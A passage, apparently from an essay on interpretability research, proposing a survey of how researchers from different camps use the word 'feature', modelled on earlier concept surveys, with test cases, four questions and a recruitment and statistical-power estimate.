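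*Questionnaire*, a draft by Stotz (1999), asked participants about their field, which ranged from genetics and ecology to veterinary science, and the subjects of their degrees. For several questions, they first marked every answer they agreed with and then chose the best one. This separates people who reject a meaning from people who accept it but prefer another. Stotz and Griffiths write in *Genes* that such studies aim to map how the concept varies and to explore the causes and effects of the variation, rather than to find the correct definition.

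### A survey about "feature"

A survey of interpretability researchers could combine these designs. Participants would first say what they work on and where they trained, then read short descriptions of results. The first would be an easy case, such as a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and affects what the model writes about it. Harder cases would include a direction that a probe can read but no later layer uses, an internal counter that matches nothing in the input, and a latent that appears with only one of nine random seeds. As in the brain survey, random halves of the sample would read versions that differ in one detail.

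For each case, participants would answer four questions:

1. Does the network have a feature here? They would rate this statement alongside "the network represents this property" and "the activations carry information about it".
2. If it is a feature, what follows? They might say whether removing it should change the output and whether another autoencoder should find it.
3. What result would make them withdraw the claim that it is a feature?
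4. How many people in their own camp, and in each of the others, would give the same answer as they did to the first question?

The first three questions match the three parts of the test for shared meaning. The fourth, adapted from Marti and colleagues' study of common nouns, would show whether camps that gave different answers knew they differed or wrongly expected to agree. If everyone gave middling answers, the word would be vague, as "representation" seems to be.

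For the weekdays on a circle, participants could say how many features there are instead of rating a statement. They would mark every answer they accept from one, two, seven and infinitely many, then choose the best. Someone who accepts all four but prefers seven is much easier to work with than someone who accepts only seven.

Finding enough participants would be difficult. Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails, though university servers blocked many. Even if every participant had come from an email, that would be about one participant for every 19 emails sent. The pragmatic camp has the equivalent of perhaps 30 to 60 full-time researchers, so the same rate would yield two or three participants. The organisers would do better to recruit in person at workshops. With 26 people from each of two camps, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations in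 one rating, at the usual 5% threshold. That is a large difference, but a survey could reasonably look for one that size where one camp mostly answers yes and the other mostly answers no.
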